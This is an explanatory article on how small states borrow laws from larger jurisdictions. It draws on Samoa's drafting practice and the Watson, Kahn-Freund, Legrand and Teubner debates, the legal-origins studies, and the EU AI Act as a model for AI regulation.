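# How small states import AI rules through legal transplants from larger jurisdictions

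## What is a legal transplant, and why do small states borrow laws?

A legal transplant is a rule, or a whole body of law, that one legal system takes from another. The jurisdiction that supplies the rule is the source state, and the one that adopts it is the receiving state. Medieval European lawyers adopted Roman law, colonial governments carried English and French law overseas, and ministries drafting statutes on companies or chemical weapons today often start from another jurisdiction's text. Small states have more reason than most to borrow, since few of them employ enough specialist lawyers to write technical law from scratch. They must now decide again whether to borrow, this time for artificial intelligence (AI), where the obvious texts to copy come from much larger jurisdictions.

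The transplant metaphor fits loosely, because an organ moves once while law tends to spread gradually. Graziadei (2006), in *Comparative Law as the Study of Transplants and Receptions*, notes that scholars also speak of reception, transfer or the circulation of legal models. The term "transplant" caught on after Watson (1974) argued in *Legal Transplants* that a society's laws do not usually grow out of that society. Watson considered borrowing the most common form of legal change, a remark that Xanthaki (2008) cites at the start of *Legal Transplants in Legislation*. Whether a borrowed rule works in the receiving state is a separate and long-running dispute. States do not always borrow by choice. Edwards (2007), in *Legal Transplants and Economics*, counts transfers from institutions as well as from countries, which would include laws that a lender requires as a condition of its loans.

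### Common law, civil law and model laws

Lawyers group legal systems with a common origin into legal families, and two families matter most here. Civil law descends from Roman law, which scholars at Bologna revived around 1070 and universities then taught to generations of judges and administrators. Legislators later wrote it into codes, and the French civil code of 1804 became the most widely imitated. Napoleon's armies imposed it at first, but Graziadei points out that force does not explain why so many states kept it, or copied it, after Napoleon fell. Common law developed in England, where centralised courts drew on lawyers trained through legal practice rather than university study of Roman law. Its judges make law as they decide cases, and a higher court's ruling binds the courts below it. British colonisation spread common law to other countries.

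A drafter in Samoa or Barbados can copy a section from a New Zealand or British Act and expect local judges to recognise its terms, its layout and the case law behind it, because the countries belong to the same legal family. Those judges may treat the foreign decisions as persuasive authority, which they can follow but do not have to.

States can also borrow from a model law, which is a draft statute that an international body publishes for them to adopt or adapt. Unlike a treaty, it binds nobody until a parliament enacts it, and the parliament may change any part of it. Regional bodies use shared drafts too. The Caribbean Community, a group of 15 nations and dependencies, seeks economic integration partly through harmonised laws. The Commonwealth Secretariat's *Commonwealth backs Caribbean network of legislative drafters* (2011) describes a three-day seminar in Barbados for the officials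 who would have to write those laws.

### How small is small?

One of the two common definitions of a small state comes from the Commonwealth, an association of 56 countries, most of them once under British rule. It sets the limit at 1.5 million people but also includes five larger members that share the same problems: Botswana, Jamaica, Lesotho, Namibia and Papua New Guinea, according to the Commonwealth Secretariat's *Small States Matters*. The Secretariat's *Stronger Together* (2026) counts 33 small states in total.

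The Forum of Small States at the United Nations is open to countries with up to about 10 million people. Singapore convened it more than thirty years ago, and it has about 108 members (Teo (2026), in *Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo*). That is more than half of the UN's membership. This higher threshold suits technology law better because it includes Singapore, New Zealand and Ireland, which makes it possible to examine whether money and staff affect how much small states copy. From here on, "small state" has this wider sense and also covers self-governing territories such as Niue.

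### One clause, from request to courtroom

Samoa, a common-law country of some 200,000 people, sets out its law-making procedure in a handbook that binds everyone who drafts its laws. Fa'asau (2012), in *Challenges Faced by Legislative Drafters in Samoa and Other USP Member Countries*, described the process from inside the Attorney General's office and gave an example of how much can depend on a single clause. When an analyst tests a substance and signs a certificate, the clause makes that certificate evidence in court.

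Once a ministry settles its policy, it sends drafting instructions to the Attorney General's office. The clause came from the instructions for a Chemical Weapons Bill in 2010, in which the ministry asked for the certificate to count as prima facie evidence, which proves a fact unless somebody rebuts it.

A drafter is supposed only to turn policy into legal language, but the instructions often lack detail because ministries have no trained policy staff. The drafter then has to do the research and propose an answer for the ministry to confirm. Fa'asau writes that drafters in this situation usually use similar Acts from other countries as precedents. Michelle Daley, a Jamaican drafter who heads the Commonwealth Association of Legislative Counsel, made a similar point in the Jamaica Gleaner's *Bad research, bad laws* (2026), saying that drafters end up doing the benchmarking that ministries should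 have done. Certificate clauses are common in Commonwealth statutes, so wording for them is easy to find.

How easily a small state can copy another country's law can depend on whether that law is online. In the Jamaica Gleaner's *Drafting law in the age of AI* (2026), Daley observed that Britain's statutes are all online and many Caribbean ones are not. An AI tool asked about maritime law can therefore give a fair first answer for Britain, but for a Caribbean state it has to piece one together from news stories. If Caribbean drafters come to rely on such tools, they will probably find British laws easier to copy than their neighbours' laws.

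Samoa had reason to adapt the clause, because a similar one had already failed in court. Section 28B of its Narcotics Act 1967 required courts to accept a certified report from a New Zealand government laboratory as conclusive evidence, without hearing from the person who wrote it, unless the defendant had reasonable grounds for a challenge. In *Police v Stehlin* (1993) the Court of Appeal held that the section breached the constitutional right to a fair trial, and Samoa later repealed it. Fa'asau's version for the 2010 bill therefore adds a subsection that lets the court call the analyst in for examination. A drafter who copied a foreign certificate clause without knowing about *Stehlin* could easily have left that subsection out.

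Fa'asau also wants drafters to ask blunter questions, such as whether the country has enough qualified people to fill two expert bodies if the foreign scheme needs them. If it doesn't, one body with some non-expert members may be enough.

Before a bill becomes law, the Attorney General certifies it, Cabinet approves it, and parliamentary staff translate it into Samoan. It then goes through three readings and a select committee, and the Head of State assents on the Prime Minister's advice.

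Judges bring foreign law back in when they decide disputes. Samoa's Land and Titles Act 1981 barred other courts from reviewing the decisions of the Land and Titles Court, but the Supreme Court reviewed them anyway where constitutional rights were at stake. Fa’asau bases the wider principle, that a clause barring review cannot shield an error of law, on *Anisminic*. The House of Lords gave that ruling in December 1968, almost seven years after Samoa's independence, and no Samoan court had to follow it. Some small states are tied more closely because they still send their final appeals to the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London.

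### Too few drafters

Small Pacific jurisdictions depend on a few people to draft their laws. In February 2010 Fa’asau counted 41 local drafters across the 12 Pacific members of the University of the South Pacific, and 11 of those worked in private practice. Kiribati, Niue and Tuvalu had none, and no figure was available for Tokelau. Samoa's government office was the largest, with seven. Most of the region's drafters had less than three years of training and experience, while an experienced Fijian colleague estimated that a drafter needs at least about five to be reasonably competent.

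In Fiji, for example, the number of government drafters has changed slowly, from five in 2010 to four in 2023. The latest figure, from The Fiji Times' *Just seven legal drafters in Fiji, reveals Green*, is seven at work and two on leave, in a country with 1,116 registered lawyers. Between 2023 and 2025, Fiji produced 81 bills and 74 sets of regulations.

Caribbean states are also short of legislative drafters. Daley describes offices with "two or three people to carry a whole legislative agenda" in the Jamaica Gleaner's *Jamaican drafts legacy in Commonwealth* (2026). Henry's *Drafters in short supply* (2022) reported that a child justice law in Barbados had stalled because there was no one to write it. Wilfred Abrahams, the minister who gave that explanation, is now Attorney General. In October 2026 he called the government's legislative programme "completely hamstrung" by the same shortage,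 according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Attorney general warns of shortages in criminal law, legislative drafting* (2026).

This also happens outside the common law. In Curaçao, whose law comes from the Dutch civil-law tradition, a member of parliament made a similar complaint to the prime minister in August 2026, according to the Curaçao Chronicle's *MFK MP Questions Whether Curaçao Needs New Agency*.

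Most of these accounts come from people who have an interest in more drafters, so some caution is warranted. When Namibia's justice minister told parliament in 2016 that only four of 16 government drafters were experienced, he was asking for N$38 million (New Era's *Justice lacks legal drafters*). But the offices are very small even on a generous reading of the figures, and Commonwealth Secretariat papers show that Commonwealth officials were already discussing the shortage at length in October 2004.

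Pay helps explain why the shortage of government drafters lasts. Around 2010, a Samoan government lawyer at the ordinary grade earned about 27,000 tala a year, whether drafting or litigating. A private consultant could earn 50,000 to more than 100,000 tala for a single drafting project of about a month. Governments therefore hire consultants, often from overseas. Fa’asau reports that most of them drafted in their own style until Samoa introduced its drafting handbook, which itself follows practice in Australia and New Zealand. Much foreign law therefore enters through the choice of drafter, before anyone decides to copy a particular Act.

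### Four reasons to borrow

The shortage explains why small states borrow so much, but not why a government picks one foreign law over another or wants the law at all. Jonathan Miller, an American law professor, offered four reasons in *A Typology of Legal Transplants* (2003), an article based largely on Argentine history.

The most obvious reason to borrow a law is to save the cost of drafting one. Watson, in a chapter also titled *Legal Transplants*, wrote of lawmakers who borrow: "It saves them from thinking!" Niue, which has fewer than 2,000 people, has also borrowed drafters from New Zealand. The New Zealand foreign ministry's *Parliamentary Counsel Office Legislative Drafting Assistance to Pacific Nations Evaluation Report* lists 20 instruments for Niue, five for the Cook Islands and two for Tokelau that New Zealand's parliamentary drafters wrote or substantially rewrote. This is not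 strictly copying, but drafters who also write New Zealand's statutes are unlikely to write very different ones for Niue.

A state may also adopt a law it does not want because of outside pressure. In the 1980s the World Bank lent to Jamaica on condition that it change its laws to suit the Bank's free-market model. Edwards, who compares Jamaica with two much larger borrowers, Kenya and the Philippines, argues that the reforms failed because the Bank did no serious study of local politics or society. It is easier to accept that the Bank neglected this study than that the neglect caused the failure, since the 1980s were a bad decade for indebted countries and the poor economic results could have had other causes.

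Miller used the term "entrepreneurial transplant" for cases where a local person or group learns a foreign legal model, presses for its adoption and profits from knowing it. For example, in 1984 the British Virgin Islands, a territory of about 30,000 people, passed a law on international business companies that drew heavily on the company law of Delaware, the state where many US corporations register. Private lawyers on the islands helped write it, together with the Attorney General and a New York lawyer, and local firms later earned fees from the companies that registered. Several Caribbean neighbours then copied the islands' law.

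The last motive is legitimacy. A prestigious source lends authority to the new law or to the government that passes it. Estonia, with about 1.3 million people, modelled its 1993 property statute mainly on German law soon after leaving the Soviet Union. German law was technically good, and choosing it also showed Estonians and foreign investors which part of Europe the country meant to rejoin. Fa'asau describes a related but more modest motive, in which a ministry insists on a bill even after its drafter advises that existing law covers the matter, so that the government can show the public it is acting.

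In practice these motives mix, and Estonia's lawmakers also saved themselves a good deal of drafting. The mix still matters after enactment, because a government that copied a law to save effort, or to be seen to act, may not have assigned anyone to apply it. Daley complains that Commonwealth parliaments too often pass laws that no one enforces.

### The EU AI Act and frontier AI

The most complete AI statute for other countries to copy is the European Union's AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024 and amended in 2026. The Act sorts uses of AI by risk and bans a few outright, including social scoring and systems that manipulate people to their harm. High-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or scoring people for credit, are lawful only if the provider manages the risks, keeps records and builds the system so that a human can oversee it. Chatbots and synthetic media are subject to lighter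 disclosure duties, and most other uses are subject to almost no duties. Companies that make general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and be built into other firms' products, must document their models, publish a summary of the training data and keep a policy for complying with EU copyright law. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 computing operations, its maker must also test it, reduce the serious risks found, secure it against theft and report serious incidents.

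Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, together with the few companies that build them. Last year's frontier model may be ordinary today. Most of the leading developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, are American, and their closest rivals are mostly Chinese. No small state is home to a leading developer. Singapore spends more on AI than most small states, and the $1 billion that Teo described for its national AI research plan goes to foundational and applied research, including work on responsible AI. A small state that regulates frontier models is therefore writing rules for companies based elsewhere. Those companies may already apply EU rules worldwide because following one standard is cheaper than following several, a pattern known as the Brussels Effect.

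## Do copied laws work in their new home?

A small state that copied the EU AI Act would have the text at once, but it is harder to say whether its courts, officials and companies would then act as their European counterparts do. Legal scholars have argued since the 1970s about whether copied laws work in their new home. They took most of their evidence from large countries, especially Britain, and they disagreed partly because they had different ideas of what it means for a law to "work".

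### Rules that outlive their makers

Watson, a historian of Roman law, was struck by how often rules outlived the societies that made them. In *Legal Transplants* he traced one set of rules on married couples' property from the Visigoths to Spain, then to California, and then to other western American states. Roman rules on when ownership and risk pass in a sale also appeared in France before the Revolution and in the Prussian code of 1794. These societies had little in common, so Watson concluded that the idea of a close relation between law and society is a fallacy. He called transplanting rules "socially easy" and thought one basic code of private law for the whole Western world would be fairly simple to draft.

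*Legal Irritants* (Teubner, 1998) summarises the argument that borrowing succeeds because of lawyers' habits. On this view, lawyers have to argue from precedent and authority, so they would rather take a rule from another legal system than invent one. Samoa's drafters, who look for similar Acts elsewhere when their instructions lack detail, fit this description well.

Modern cases can support Watson too. *The Viability of Transplanted Law* (1997) found that Kazakhstan had accepted an imported code on foreign investment, although the code neither came from nor suited the country's culture. But an investment code matters mainly to investors and the officials and lawyers who deal with them, so only a small group needed to accept it.

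Watson's histories are good evidence that rules spread between legal systems but poor evidence of what they achieve in their new home, because a rule can remain in codes and treatises for centuries while few people obey it. His examples also come largely from private law, which governs dealings between individuals. Teubner cites research by William Ewald on the American Revolution that roughly supports Watson on private law but contradicts him on public law, where politics changed the rules directly. A statute that creates an AI regulator and lets it fine companies is public law. Copyright, which gives authors rights they can enforce in court themselves, is closer to the kind of law Watson studied.

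### Kidneys and carburettors

In *On Uses and Misuses of Comparative Law*, Otto Kahn-Freund (1974) argued that how safely legislators can use a foreign model is a matter of degree. He compared some legal rules to a transplanted kidney, which the body may reject, and others to a carburettor, which a mechanic can move from one car to another if it is fitted properly. Most rules lie somewhere between the two. International limits on a shipowner's liability are close to the carburettor, while trial by jury is close to the kidney. French and German liberals imported jury trials from England in the nineteenth century, but the legal profession hated them, and by 1941 both countries had replaced them with mixed panels of judges and lay members.

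Kahn-Freund's method for placing a rule on this scale started from Montesquieu, who wrote in the eighteenth century that it would be a great coincidence if one nation's laws suited another. Montesquieu's reasons included climate, religion, trade and customs as well as politics. Kahn-Freund thought that industry, cities and mass media had reduced most of these differences, at least among developed countries, while political differences had grown. He therefore thought a legislator should ask who holds power in the source state, including unions, business groups and churches as well as courts and ministries, and whether the rule depends on them.

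Kahn-Freund used divorce law as evidence that culture had become a weaker barrier to legal transplants. Few subjects are closer to religion and custom, yet divorce for the breakdown of a marriage, without proof of a "matrimonial offence", spread from Australia and New Zealand to England within a decade. Ireland's constitution banned divorce, which he attributed to the political power of the Catholic hierarchy. Irish voters lifted the ban in 1995, after the hierarchy had lost much of that power. The timing fits his theory, but the Irish had also become less devout by then, so the case cannot separate the effect of political power from that of culture.

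Britain's Industrial Relations Act 1971 is a better test because it combined two kinds of borrowing. Its protection against unfair dismissal was a diluted version of German law, which reached Britain through an International Labour Organisation recommendation. Its rules on unions came mostly from the United States. They presumed that written collective agreements were binding contracts, restricted the closed shop (a workplace that employs only union members), and let a new court order ballots and cooling-off periods before major strikes.

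Kahn-Freund expected the dismissal rules to work and the union rules to fail. An American collective agreement was normally a formal document for a single plant, which a court could interpret like any other contract, whereas a British one was often a resolution of a standing joint council, one stage in a continuing negotiation. Under the Act, judges also had to decide whether a strike was likely to gravely injure the economy. Kahn-Freund argued that the executive can leave such a decision to a court in a presidential system, but that in a parliamentary system it belongs to ministers who answer to Parliament.

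Parliament repealed the Act in July 1974, six months after the lecture appeared in print, but kept the protection against unfair dismissal, which British workers still have. This looks like a successful prediction, but the unions would probably have fought any law that restricted strikes so heavily, wherever its wording came from. They had no reason to fight a law that protected their members' jobs. The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether a law's foreign origin matters, and somewhat better evidence for Kahn-Freund's view that organised groups decide which borrowed rules last.

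### Can meaning travel?

In *The Impossibility of "Legal Transplants"* (1997), Pierre Legrand, a professor at the Sorbonne, argues that laws cannot be transplanted. In his view, a rule consists of words and a meaning, and its interpreters supply much of the meaning from their language, their legal education and assumptions they are barely aware of. A legislature that copies the words does not import those interpreters. Its own lawyers give the words a local meaning, so the result is a different rule that looks the same.

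His main example is *O'Reilly v Mackman* (1982), in which the House of Lords held that people who challenge public bodies must normally use a special procedure rather than an ordinary lawsuit. English lawyers had noticed the distinction between public-law and private-law disputes in France, where it had developed alongside specialist administrative judges and an inquisitorial procedure. England had neither, and its lawyers argued at length about which cases counted as public.

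Legrand admits that he makes his general claim before any empirical demonstration, and some evidence goes against it. Britain's race relations laws took the phrase "national origins" from the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Kahn-Freund suggested that the words might mean something very different in a country without America's long history of immigration. In 1972 the House of Lords held that they did not cover a person's legal nationality, so a London council could keep a Polish citizen off its housing list. The US Supreme Court read the phrase the same way on this point in 1973, when it allowed an employer to refuse to hire a Mexican woman because she was not a US citizen.

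Watson replied to Legrand by comparing a borrowed law to a tomato seedling. A gardener who buys one gives it different soil, fertiliser and sun, and it may flourish or wither, but nobody says it has become another plant. He added that he had never expected a borrowed rule to operate identically abroad. Even within one legal system, a ban on cocaine means different things to a dealer, a recreational user and the neighbours. He cared that a shared text makes two systems more alike. His example was E. R. N. Arntz, a Belgian jurist whose civil law textbook, written for Belgian readers decades after Napoleon's fall, sold so well in France that the second edition covered the law of both countries.

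Part of this dispute is only about the word "transplant". If any change in meaning produces a new rule, no transplant can succeed, whatever the evidence. Legrand quotes the writer Eva Hoffman's remark that translating a text without changing its meaning requires moving its audience too. His account of interpreters is useful even to someone who rejects his conclusion, because small common-law states share interpreters with larger ones to an unusual extent. When a Caribbean state sends its final appeals to the Privy Council, the judges who interpret its copied statute are mostly the same people who interpret the original in the UK Supreme Court.

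Even those judges allow for local differences. In *Invercargill City Council v Hamlin* (1996), a New Zealand homeowner sued a council whose inspector had passed defective foundations. The House of Lords had recently ruled out such claims in England, but the Privy Council let New Zealand keep its more generous rule. Teubner cites the case as a sign that one general principle can properly lead to different decisions in different societies.

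Drafters also write some laws for use in many countries. Frankenberg (2010), in *Constitutional transfer*, compares making constitutions to shopping at IKEA, with drafters everywhere taking standardised parts from a common stock and assembling them at home. A model law is similarly standardised. Its drafters have already removed most of what ties it to a single country, so it has less meaning to lose when another state adopts it, but that state has more work to do to fit it into its own legal system.

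### Good faith in British contracts

Teubner, a German legal sociologist then at the London School of Economics, preferred to call an imported rule an "irritant" because it sets off a series of unplanned changes in the receiving system, which also alter the rule. He thought both sides were wrong to use the transplant metaphor, which suggests that the body either accepts or rejects the organ.

In 1994, Britain copied a 1993 EU directive on consumer contracts into its own regulations. Under these rules, a contract term is unfair if, "contrary to the requirement of good faith", it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. But English contract law had no general duty of good faith. In *Walford v Miles* (1992), the House of Lords had called a duty to negotiate in good faith "inherently repugnant to the adversarial position of the parties".

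German judges had long used the principle of good faith, set out in a short clause of the civil code of 1900, to create duties to inform and cooperate, to stop people from abusing their contractual rights, and to rewrite contracts after economic upheavals. Professors then organised these decisions into an elaborate system. According to Teubner, the principle also suited German business, where banks financed firms for the long term, firms dealt with the same suppliers for years, and business associations negotiated standard terms for whole industries. Duties of loyalty and cooperation helped to hold these relationships together.

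Britain had short-term finance, weak business associations and courts that distrusted them. In a 1983 case about defective cabbage seed, a law lord treated the whole seed trade's years of using a limit on liability as a point against that limit. In German courts, it makes no difference whether one firm or a trade association wrote the standard terms. Teubner thought British business would have reacted with "cool indifference" if judges had imposed German-style duties to cooperate. He predicted instead that judges would develop good faith case by case, for common kinds of relationship such as landlord and tenant, and that it would come to limit what powerful firms could do to others.

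Later cases support Teubner on the method. In 2001 the House of Lords read the borrowed phrase "good faith" as a requirement of fair and open dealing, and upheld the bank's disputed term. In *Yam Seng* (2013), a dispute over Manchester United toiletries, a High Court judge found an implied duty of good faith in a long-term distribution agreement. Other judges have since found such duties in some "relational" contracts without adopting a general one. Teubner was less accurate about the content, because the duties in these commercial cases include honesty and some sharing of information, and so are closer to German cooperation than he expected.

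A legislator might not mind this, because the directive was meant to protect consumers. By 1996 the Office of Fair Trading, then Britain's consumer regulator, was using the regulations against unfair standard terms. The rule could do much to protect consumers without resembling the German one. Britain kept the phrase in its Consumer Rights Act 2015, which is still in force after Brexit.

Teubner also revised Kahn-Freund's scale. Some law is only loosely connected to the rest of society, through the occasional court case, and importing it mainly troubles lawyers. Other law is closely tied to one field, which may be politics but may also be the economy, health or technology. Importing it meets resistance in that field as well as in the courts. Rules about how companies must test and document AI systems are surely of this second kind, since they depend on engineers' methods and industry standards.

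### A test on 49 countries

All of this rests on examples that each scholar chose himself. Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard tried to settle part of the matter with statistics in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (2001, published in a journal in 2003). They examined why some countries have more effective legal institutions than others, a quality they call "legality".

One study of legal transplants separated countries that developed their legal orders internally, such as England and France, from countries that received their law from elsewhere. It called a transplant receptive if the country adapted the foreign law to its own conditions or if its people already knew the law's basic principles, and unreceptive if neither was true. The argument is that people who understand a law will use it, and that this demand gives lawyers and officials a reason to maintain and improve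 it. A law that is neither adapted nor familiar may go unused.

The legality index combines five existing ratings for each country: the efficiency of its courts, the rule of law, corruption, the risk that the government would seize property, and the risk that it would break contracts. Countries that score well on one of these tend to score well on the others, so a single index can summarize all five. Its weights come from principal component analysis, a statistical method that chooses them to capture as much of the variation as possible.

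Berkowitz and colleagues found that how a country received its law mattered more for legality than which legal family the law came from. Countries with home-grown or receptively transplanted law had more effective institutions than countries with unreceptive transplants. Reception also had a strong indirect effect on economic development, because countries with higher legality were richer. The effect of legal family changed when they measured legality in other ways. A separate statistical literature examines whether laws spread within legal families.

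The weakest step is deciding from each country's legal history whether it "adapted" a foreign law, and it's hard to do that without knowing which countries ended up well governed. Each country also gets one label for its whole legal system, which hides differences between areas of law. Kahn-Freund notes that Japan took over German contract law but changed the family law before adopting it, and that Turkey adopted the entire Swiss civil code, whose family rules many villagers then ignored.

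The causes are also uncertain. The ratings describe the late twentieth century, while many of the transplants took place in the nineteenth or earlier. Countries familiar with the law were often those where European settlers had brought it, as in Australia and New Zealand, and the settlers also brought money, schooling and political connections. Capable governments are also more likely to adapt a foreign law, so capability could explain both the adaptation and the good institutions. This problem is especially serious for small states, where careful adaptation depends on having an experienced drafter, as Fa'asau's account of Samoa showed. The sample came from earlier research on countries with stock markets and left out the very smallest states, and the ratings largely reflect what investors cared about.

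So the study does not show that adapting a statute will make it work. It does give a reason to doubt that a shared legal family is enough, and its results match the older case studies' finding that a law needs people in the receiving state who understand it and want to use it.

### Predictions for a copied technology statute

Each position implies something different about what should happen after a small state copies a law on copyright, personal data, online safety or AI.

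| Position | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Watson | The text spreads easily between very different societies, and drafters keep most of the wording | Legislatures often reject or rewrite the text because it does not suit local conditions |
| Kahn-Freund | Definitions and technical rules settle in; regulators and enforcement powers change or fail where power is organised differently | A copied regulator works well without the political support it had in the source state |
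| Legrand | The words stay the same, but local judges and officials use them differently | Courts in both states keep reaching the same results over many years |
| Teubner | The rule sets off unplanned changes in case law and business practice, and the two states drift apart | Law and business practice in the two states become more alike |
| Berkowitz and colleagues | Enforcement is weak where the state neither adapted the law nor had people who already knew its principles | States that copied word for word, with no local demand, enforce as well as the others |

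Watson and Legrand would both expect identical wording in two statutes, so comparing the texts cannot show which of them is right. That requires court decisions and enforcement records, which small states often lack. A lack of cases is also ambiguous, because the regulator may have no staff, or companies may already comply because a larger market requires the same thing.

Frontier AI companies are based elsewhere, a complication none of these scholars had in mind, so local habits have less influence over whether the companies obey. Kahn-Freund's question about power therefore matters more than the others, but here the organised interest most affected by the rule is outside the country.

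## Do laws spread along legal-family lines?

In company law, common-law governments have looked almost entirely to other common-law countries for models. The most detailed evidence comes from Spamann's *Contemporary Legal Transplants* (2009), which searched for foreign influence on company and securities law in 32 countries during the second half of the twentieth century.

### Whose cases do lawyers cite?

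Nine of the 32 countries Spamann studied had common-law systems: Australia, Hong Kong, India, Ireland, Kenya, Malaysia, New Zealand, Nigeria and Singapore. Seven countries in Latin America and North Africa followed French civil law, as did the 16 African members of OHADA, an organisation that adopts uniform business laws for its members. Spamann read the leading company-law textbooks, noted which countries' cases and statutes they cited, and where possible found out where the textbook writers had studied. Spamann also checked the statutes' drafting histories to see which foreign models and advisers the drafters had used. Spamann did not measure how much of each text matched its model, because a few local words can reverse the effect of a copied section.

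In Irish textbooks, at most a third of the cases were Irish, and most of the rest were English. Even among cases decided after independence, textbooks from Kenya and Malaysia cited more foreign than local ones, and those from Nigeria and Singapore cited at least as many foreign as local ones. Indian textbooks cited mostly local cases from that period. None of the books from the nine common-law countries drew on sources from outside the common-law world. The leading American, French and German treatises cited no foreign law.

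The wording of a statute can show when a country copied it. In 1948 the UK gave minority shareholders a remedy against "oppressive" conduct by those who control a company. An official review in 1962 proposed extending the remedy to "unfairly prejudicial" conduct. India, Ireland and Kenya copied the UK Act before or soon after that proposal, and all three still had the narrow wording when Spamann finished the survey in 2006. Hong Kong adopted the wider wording in 1978, two years before the UK did.

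Singapore's Companies Act of 1967 copied Malaysia's Act of 1965. Malaysia had based its Act on a 1961 Act of the Australian state of Victoria, which was itself based on the UK Act of 1948. When Singapore later copied Australian securities law, its drafters left in a cross-reference with the Australian section number.

French-speaking countries also kept to French models. OHADA's uniform company law of 1997 closely follows the French statute, and even Moroccan treatises in Arabic cite mostly French sources. Latin America was more mixed. The standard Venezuelan work cited mainly Argentine, French, Italian and Spanish authors, but Brazil, Chile and Colombia all added some US features to their company laws between 1976 and 1995. Common-law models therefore reached civil-law countries, but Spamann found no borrowing in the other direction.

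Only four of the nine common-law jurisdictions in the sample have fewer than 10 million people: Hong Kong, Ireland, New Zealand and Singapore. Spamann chose larger places because they publish more law books, and argued that this would understate copying, since large countries can more easily write their own laws. That is plausible, given how few drafters the smallest states employ. But the sample also leaves out mixed systems, which combine common and civil law and are found in several small states, including Malta, Mauritius and Saint Lucia. The study therefore cannot show which legal family these states borrow from more.

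### The legal-origins debate

In *Law and Finance* (1998), the economists Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny scored 49 countries on how well their laws protected shareholders. A country earned one point for each of six rules, such as letting shareholders vote by post or giving minority shareholders a remedy against oppression. Common-law countries averaged 4.0 points and French civil-law countries 2.3. The economists concluded that common law protects investors better and that better protection leads to larger stock markets and more widely spread share ownership.

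La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer restated legal origins theory in broader terms in 2008. They described a legal origin as a style of controlling economic life. In their account, common law supports market outcomes, while civil law replaces them with outcomes the state prefers. If they are right, a small state's legal family would influence even the laws it wrote without a foreign model.

The shareholder index turned out to contain many errors. For a 2006 discussion paper, Spamann rescored 46 countries with the help of local lawyers, applying the original definitions consistently. The published version, *The "Antidirector Rights Index" Revisited* (2010), corrects the scores of 33 of the 46. The correlation between the old and new scores was only 0.53, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. More than a hundred articles had used the index by then.

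With the corrected scores, common-law countries no longer protected shareholders significantly better than civil-law countries. Spamann's working paper *'Law and Finance' Revisited* (2008) also found that the scores did not predict the size of stock markets, how widely investors held shares or how well markets withstood financial crises. Some of the original results survived when La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes, Shleifer and Simeon Djankov changed the definitions in 2005. Spamann objected that the parts of the index behind those results were especially open to reverse causation, since a country with many investors may pass laws to please them.

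The recount concerned only one index, and the legal-origins literature also covers labour regulation, military conscription and other subjects. For the sake of argument, *Contemporary Legal Transplants* accepts that common-law and civil-law countries differ in these ways and proposes copying as the reason. On a later index of rules against self-dealing by company insiders, which runs up to 1, Singapore scored 1, Malaysia and the UK 0.95, and France 0.38. Yet almost every listed company in Singapore and Malaysia had a large shareholder, as in France, and both governments were heavily involved in the economy. If each country had written its own rules to suit its own economy, Singapore's would probably look more French, but its drafters had British and Australian texts to work from.

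The choice of model can also determine which ideas a legislature considers. Germany requires companies to give workers seats on their boards. After communism, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Slovakia and Slovenia adopted versions of this rule, while India, with its long socialist tradition, did not. Spamann attributes the difference to where lawyers looked for models. Lawyers in those European countries looked to Germany, while Indian lawyers looked to England, which had no such rule.

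In the nineteenth century, Francis Galton objected to a study of marriage customs in 350 cultures because cultures that had borrowed a custom from one another were not independent cases. Statisticians call this Galton's Problem. Likewise, nine countries that copied the UK's 1948 Act provide much less evidence about how common law affects an economy than nine independent cases would.

Ramseyer (2009), in *Mixing-and-Matching Across (Legal) Family Lines*, makes a different objection to the legal-origins studies. If countries can easily borrow laws from another legal family, their own family does not constrain them and cannot explain how their economies perform. Latin America's use of US models fits that argument, but the Commonwealth's record in company law does not, because Commonwealth legislatures were free to borrow from France and hardly any seem to have tried.

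### Family, language or empire?

Colonial powers imposed a legal family on most countries, along with a language, schools and trade routes. Klerman, Mahoney, Spamann and colleagues (2014) report that, for these countries, legal origin is almost perfectly correlated with the colonial power's policies. It is therefore hard to tell from large-sample statistics which of the two matters.

Spamann tried to separate the effects of legal family and colonial ties using UNESCO figures on where students from each country went to university abroad between 2001 and 2005. After adjusting for each destination's overall popularity, about 3.3 times as many students went to a country in the same legal family as to one outside it. That ratio fell to about 1.4 once Spamann also adjusted for colonial ties, so those ties accounted for most of the apparent effect of legal family. Students were about 25 times more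 likely to choose the former colonial power than another destination. The figures cover students of every subject, so they are evidence of ties between countries but only indirect evidence about lawyers.

Economists have found that countries with the same legal origin also trade and invest more with each other than colonial ties alone would explain. A government with such partners has a commercial reason to use laws they recognise, even if its own lawyers would prefer others.

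The effect of language is harder to isolate, because lawyers in all nine common-law countries work in English. The United States also uses English and the common law, yet textbooks elsewhere cited US cases much less often than English ones, so something besides language and legal family must explain the preference for English law.

Ireland's Companies Act of 1963 included the UK's remedy for oppressed shareholders, even though Ireland had ended appeals to the Privy Council in London in 1933 and left the Commonwealth in 1949. The training of lawyers explains this borrowing better than those appeals do. Most authors of the Irish textbooks had studied law in England, and they cited more English than Irish cases.

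### Four mechanisms

Political scientists usually identify four mechanisms by which policies spread, each of which should leave different evidence. Spamann takes the list from Beth Simmons, Frank Dobbin and Geoffrey Garrett (2006).

| Mechanism | Why the government copies | Trace to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | A lender or stronger state demands the law | A loan, treaty or trade deal that requires it; enactment close to a deadline |
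| Competition | Rivals for the same investment or trade already have it | Rivals legislate in quick succession; ministers talk about investors |
| Learning | Evidence from abroad suggests that it works | Reports compare several models and their results; drafters drop the parts that failed |
| Emulation | A country it admires or resembles has it | The government follows a familiar source without evidence of results, and keeps parts it cannot use |

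Coercion is usually the easiest mechanism to document. After the Asian financial crisis of 1997, for example, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank pressed Indonesia and South Korea to adopt new bankruptcy laws. Competition, learning and emulation often appear together. In 2002 a Singapore government committee recommended adopting the UK's forthcoming companies law, with minor changes to remove EU influences. The committee wanted a model that businesses around the world would recognise, which is a competitive motive. Its decision to reject Delaware's company law, partly because Singapore lacked the American means of enforcement, including class actions, looks like learning. But the UK had not finished its new law, so nobody could yet have learned how it worked. The committee's remaining reason, that Singapore's professionals were used to UK law, is closer to emulation.

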